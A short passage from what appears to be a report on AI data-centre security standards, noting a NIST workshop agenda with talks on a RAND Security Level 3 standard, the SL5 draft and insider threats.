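That separate work does not seem to have appeared by mid-October 2026, though there are signs of activity. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes a session on physical and personnel security and a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for a security standard. It also lists a talk on a RAND standard for Security Level 3, and one by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 draft, on adapting the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres. A level 3 standard could be more useful to most operators in the near term, since it requires less than SL5 but still has to address insiders.
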